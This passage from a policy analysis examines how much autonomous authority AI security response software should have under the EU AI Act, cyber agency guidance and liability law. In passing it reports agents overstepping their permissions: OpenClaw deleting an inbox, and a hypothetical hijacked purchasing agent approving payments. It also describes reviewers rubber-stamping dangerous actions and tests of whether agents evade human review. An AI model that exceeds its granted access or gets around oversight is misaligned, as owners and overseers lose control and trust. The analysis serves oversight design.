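The amendments also weakened Article 4, the duty most likely to apply to a security team today. It applied to every AI system, high-risk or not, and required vendors and buyers to ensure that their staff understood AI. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A company could probably comply by offering its analysts a suitable course, without measuring how many of the system's mistaken actions they catch.

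### Why security software is rarely high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" from the definition of safety components.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this exclusion even to software that acts by itself, such as an AI honeypot, a decoy that attracts attackers and then identifies and neutralises threats in real time. The guidelines also limit the infrastructure category to organisations that a national government has designated as critical, so most companies that buy response software would fall outside it even without the exclusion.

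The guidelines are not law, and the European Commission says their examples are not exhaustive. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026 and that national authorities will start from its interpretation.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, an online guide to the Act, gives more examples. These and the honeypot show that a system's authority has little effect on its classification.

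| System | What it does | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| AI honeypot | Neutralises attacks in real time | No |
| Security monitoring for a power grid's networks | Alerts security staff | No |
| Anomaly detection for running a power grid | Supports decisions about load, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Fire alarm control in a cloud data centre | Protects people and the building | Yes |

The Commission counts a system as high-risk if it directly protects people or infrastructure from physical harm. There is a good case for this test, since most security software can't injure anyone and a lengthy assessment before each release could leave customers without protection against new attacks. But this means the high-risk category can include software that advises on a grid shutdown but not software that disables accounts without approval.

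Security software that can disconnect equipment with physical effects, such as the controller of a water pump, is hard to classify. The grid monitoring system in the Commission's example operates separately from the systems that control the grid, so the example doesn't settle this case. The amended Act's definition of a safety component includes one whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", which a mistaken disconnection at a waterworks could do. But the preamble excludes pure cybersecurity tools, and the amendments let the vendor's stated purpose determine whether a system has a safety function. A vendor that describes its product only as a security tool therefore has a strong argument that the duties don't apply, whatever equipment the product can disconnect.

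Product safety law may also bring some security software under the high-risk rules. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes an earlier interpretation in which the Commission treated AI security components in internet-connected devices as high-risk. The draft guidelines still allow AI in radio equipment to fall under the high-risk rules through product law. A security component inside a wireless router might therefore face duties that the same component on a company's server would not. It is unclear whether the earlier interpretation still holds under the narrower definition of a safety component.

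The Act's definition of AI doesn't cover software that only executes rules people wrote. A company could therefore give a crude rule authority over every server without triggering the Act's duties or the insurers' AI exclusions.

### What the cyber agencies advise

The cyber agencies are much stricter than the AI Act about authority. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber agency, announced their joint guidance on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. People should approve any high-impact action beforehand, and the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

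The agencies illustrate the danger with a hypothetical agent that handles purchasing. To avoid friction, a company gives it wide access to payments, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only on the day it goes live. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made each request. They recommend checking authorisation again at every request, at a central point that the agent can't bypass, which would be a hard limit of the kind Knight Capital lacked.

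The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk ahead of "efficiency gains". This is the clearest official warning against giving autonomous systems authority in order to save on staff.

The guidance fits containment less well than purchasing. It mainly concerns agents built on language models, so a conventional detection engine with authority over the same servers is outside its focus. It also recommends that an agent stop and pass the problem to a person whenever it is uncertain. This is safe for a purchasing agent because a late payment seldom does much harm, but in containment, stopping can be more dangerous than acting. Software might be only 50% sure that an attacker controls a laptop at 3 a.m., when nobody will answer until 8 a.m. If the delay would cost \$200,000 in a real attack and a mistaken isolation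 would cost \$2,000, waiting costs an average of \$100,000 and isolating the laptop costs an average of \$1,000.

A company could reconcile the advice with this example by classifying laptop isolation as low-risk. The agencies recommend grading actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and isolating a laptop would probably get a lower risk grade than acting on a domain administrator's account.

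For factories, power stations and similar plants, the agencies refer readers to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. CISA and its partners advise operators to keep people responsible for safety, build in failsafes, and not rely on language models for safety decisions. This advice is also voluntary, but it addresses physical harm that the AI Act may miss because of its exclusion for security software.

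### Authority that a system has to earn

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates the country's digital sector, published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in 2026. As Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) summarise it in the Singapore Consensus, organisations should require approval in four situations:

- the decision has high stakes;
- nobody can reverse the action;
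- the agent is behaving unusually;
- the action crosses a boundary that the user has set.

The authority also applied the framework to OpenClaw, the agent that deleted a Meta research director's inbox, and recommended putting the kill switch on separate infrastructure that the agent can't tamper with. A Chinese standards committee similarly calls for "circuit breakers" on highly autonomous operations.

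The Singapore Consensus is a statement by researchers, not a policy document. One of its principles is that expanded autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default". Companies would require more approval at first and relax it as an agent proves reliable. Microsoft does the opposite by starting new customers on full automation. Darktrace's path from human confirmation to active mode is closer to the principle.

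How long a record a system needs depends on what its mistakes cost. Rearranging the earlier test for a safe grant of authority gives the precision at which acting alone becomes the better choice:

$$p > \frac{hC - w}{D + hC}$$

The table uses the delay cost, approval cost and review rate from the first worked example. The last column shows how many correct actions in a row a company would need to see to be 95% confident that the system meets the required precision.

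| Cost of a mistaken action | Precision needed | Correct actions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| \$2,000 | 5% | 1 |
| \$100,000 | 71% | 9 |
| \$500,000 | 93% | 39 |
| \$3.97 million | 99% | 299 |

On these figures, software could earn authority over ordinary laptops almost immediately. Earning it over servers where a mistake costs \$500,000 would take about two years at 20 server isolations a year. The software might never earn authority over the most critical systems, because the vendor would update the detector many times before the record was long enough. The company can collect the record without risk by counting the software's correct proposals while a person still approves each one.

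Authority should also shrink when performance gets worse. Bengio and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services scheme that automatically lowers an agent's autonomy when it detects a security event. This makes sense if attackers may have taken over the agent. But if the scheme were applied to response software without an exception, it would reduce the software's authority during the attacks it was bought to stop.

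### Financial supervisors and liability

Financial firms already face binding limits on trading software, but supervisors have been more tentative about AI agents that do other work. In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that agents may act without human validation or go beyond the authority a user meant to give them. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a person in the loop, how to track what agents do, and how to restrict their actions. The report creates no new legal duties, but FINRA's existing supervision rules still apply to firms that use agents.

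Liability could limit how much authority buyers delegate to these systems without anyone having to specify the right level. The revised EU Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries, damage to private property and loss of personal files caused by defects, even if nobody proves negligence. A patient injured by a mistaken disconnection might therefore have a claim against the software's maker. A shop that lost a day's sales would have no claim under the directive, so the liability caps in its contract would still limit what it could recover.

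None of the major AI proposals in the US Congress has become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes one of them, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The act would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

The draft's effect on response software would depend on its definitions. If a model isolates a healthy server exactly as the buyer configured it to, the developer could argue that the action was intended. Liability would fall on the company that developed the model, which may be neither the vendor of the response product nor the buyer that set its permissions. The developer would then have a reason to build in limits or raise its prices. But the buyer's incentive to limit the system's authority could weaken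 if injured customers claimed against the developer instead.

### Official pressure to act faster

Governments also push companies to respond more quickly, sometimes by law. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires them to design network connections that can be cut instantly to stop an attack from spreading. It lists automatic isolation of affected systems as one option. The act doesn't require firms to let software isolate systems without approval, but having to cut connections instantly gives them a good reason to allow it.

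Other guidance encourages automation less strongly. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) promotes AI-based defensive tools for critical infrastructure, and NIST suggests that organisations consider automating some containment. The Singapore Consensus calls for human oversight of agents, but its research priorities also include tools that favour defenders and speed up the repair of vulnerabilities.

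These aims can be compatible. A company can isolate laptops automatically and still require approval before software changes its sign-in system. But officials promoting "AI-enabled" or "automated" defence seldom distinguish between these two kinds of action, so an executive could cite the same policy to justify automating either.

### When the required person adds little

When a rule requires a human to approve a system's actions, that person may approve even dangerous ones, as most testers did in Anthropic's coding experiment. Bengio and colleagues report that Singapore's cyber agency and the Chinese standards committee both treat overwhelmed reviewers as a separate risk.

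Article 14 addresses part of the problem by requiring that overseers can remain aware of their tendency to trust the machine. Awareness alone may not help an analyst reviewing the 60th request of the night. The cyber agencies recommend regularly testing whether an agent can get around safeguards such as human review. These tests examine the agent, so they wouldn't show whether a reviewer misses its unintentional mistakes.

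None of these measures sets a minimum share of mistakes that a reviewer must catch. Without one, a company can satisfy an approval requirement at low cost by giving one analyst hundreds of requests, and can then blame that analyst when a mistake gets through.

Human involvement can even take a system outside the AI Act's strictest rules. In another of its examples, the European Commission treats anomaly detection for a power grid as not high-risk because a human operator checks the results. If the operator only glances at them, the vendor still avoids the high-risk duties, even though the software effectively makes the decision. The Commission doesn't say how thorough the check has to be.

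This objection is strongest against frequent, routine approvals and much weaker against approval of a few disruptive actions a year. It doesn't apply to hard limits, which work whether or not anyone is paying attention.

### Whether a fixed cap would slow defenders

A law requiring approval for every server isolation would slow only defenders. A criminal group that can reach a second machine in 27 seconds would usually do so before an engineer could wake up and read the alert.

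A fixed cap also applies equally to accurate and inaccurate software. In the earlier insurance example, requiring approval raised losses at the company whose software had a precision of 0.99 and reduced them at the company whose software had a precision of 0.80. A single rule for both companies would harm one of them, and a regulator usually can't observe how precise either company's software is.

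European trading rules avoid much of this problem by requiring each firm to have limits without dictating the numbers. Security regulators could similarly require a company to set a maximum number of automatic isolations, enforce it with separate software and justify it to an inspector. A company could still comply with a limit too high to be useful, as at Citigroup.

A cap could also allow alternatives to approval. Zheng and colleagues describe an internal ExxonMobil scheme in which a supervised agent's action must be approved or reversible, or the company must have a way to limit the damage. Under such a rule, software could isolate a laptop immediately because staff can release it later. It could also block a server's suspicious connections while an engineer decides whether to take the whole server offline.

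That compromise fails when only a broad action would stop the attack, for example when an intruder already controls the administrator accounts. A company could plan for this by granting emergency authority in advance, but only for severe and well-supported alerts. The cyber agencies' guidance does not explicitly make this exception, and its advice against high-impact action without approval seems to rule it out for AI agents.

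### Whether regulators have punished excessive authority

There is no well-known case outside trading in which a regulator penalised a company for giving security response software too much authority. The AI Act's fines for poor oversight can't apply before December 2027, and the US cases over exaggerated AI claims were against the companies that made those claims.

The US Federal Trade Commission came closest to addressing delegated responses in 2023, when it acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over software that identified suspected shoplifters by their faces. The software wrongly flagged customers, and staff followed, searched or confronted some of them. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security in its shops for five years. Rite Aid was a buyer that had failed to check its system's accuracy, but the case concerned employees acting on bad alerts, not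 software responding on its own.

By contrast, Capita was fined £14 million partly for slow containment. A security chief who compares these precedents has more reason to fear a penalty for acting too late than for isolating a healthy server.

Existing law could apply when an autonomous response system isolates a computer or network by mistake. UK and EU data protection rules require organisations to keep personal data available as well as confidential. If a hospital's software wrongly cut doctors off from patient records, a regulator could ask why the hospital had given it that authority and whether anyone had tested how to restore access.
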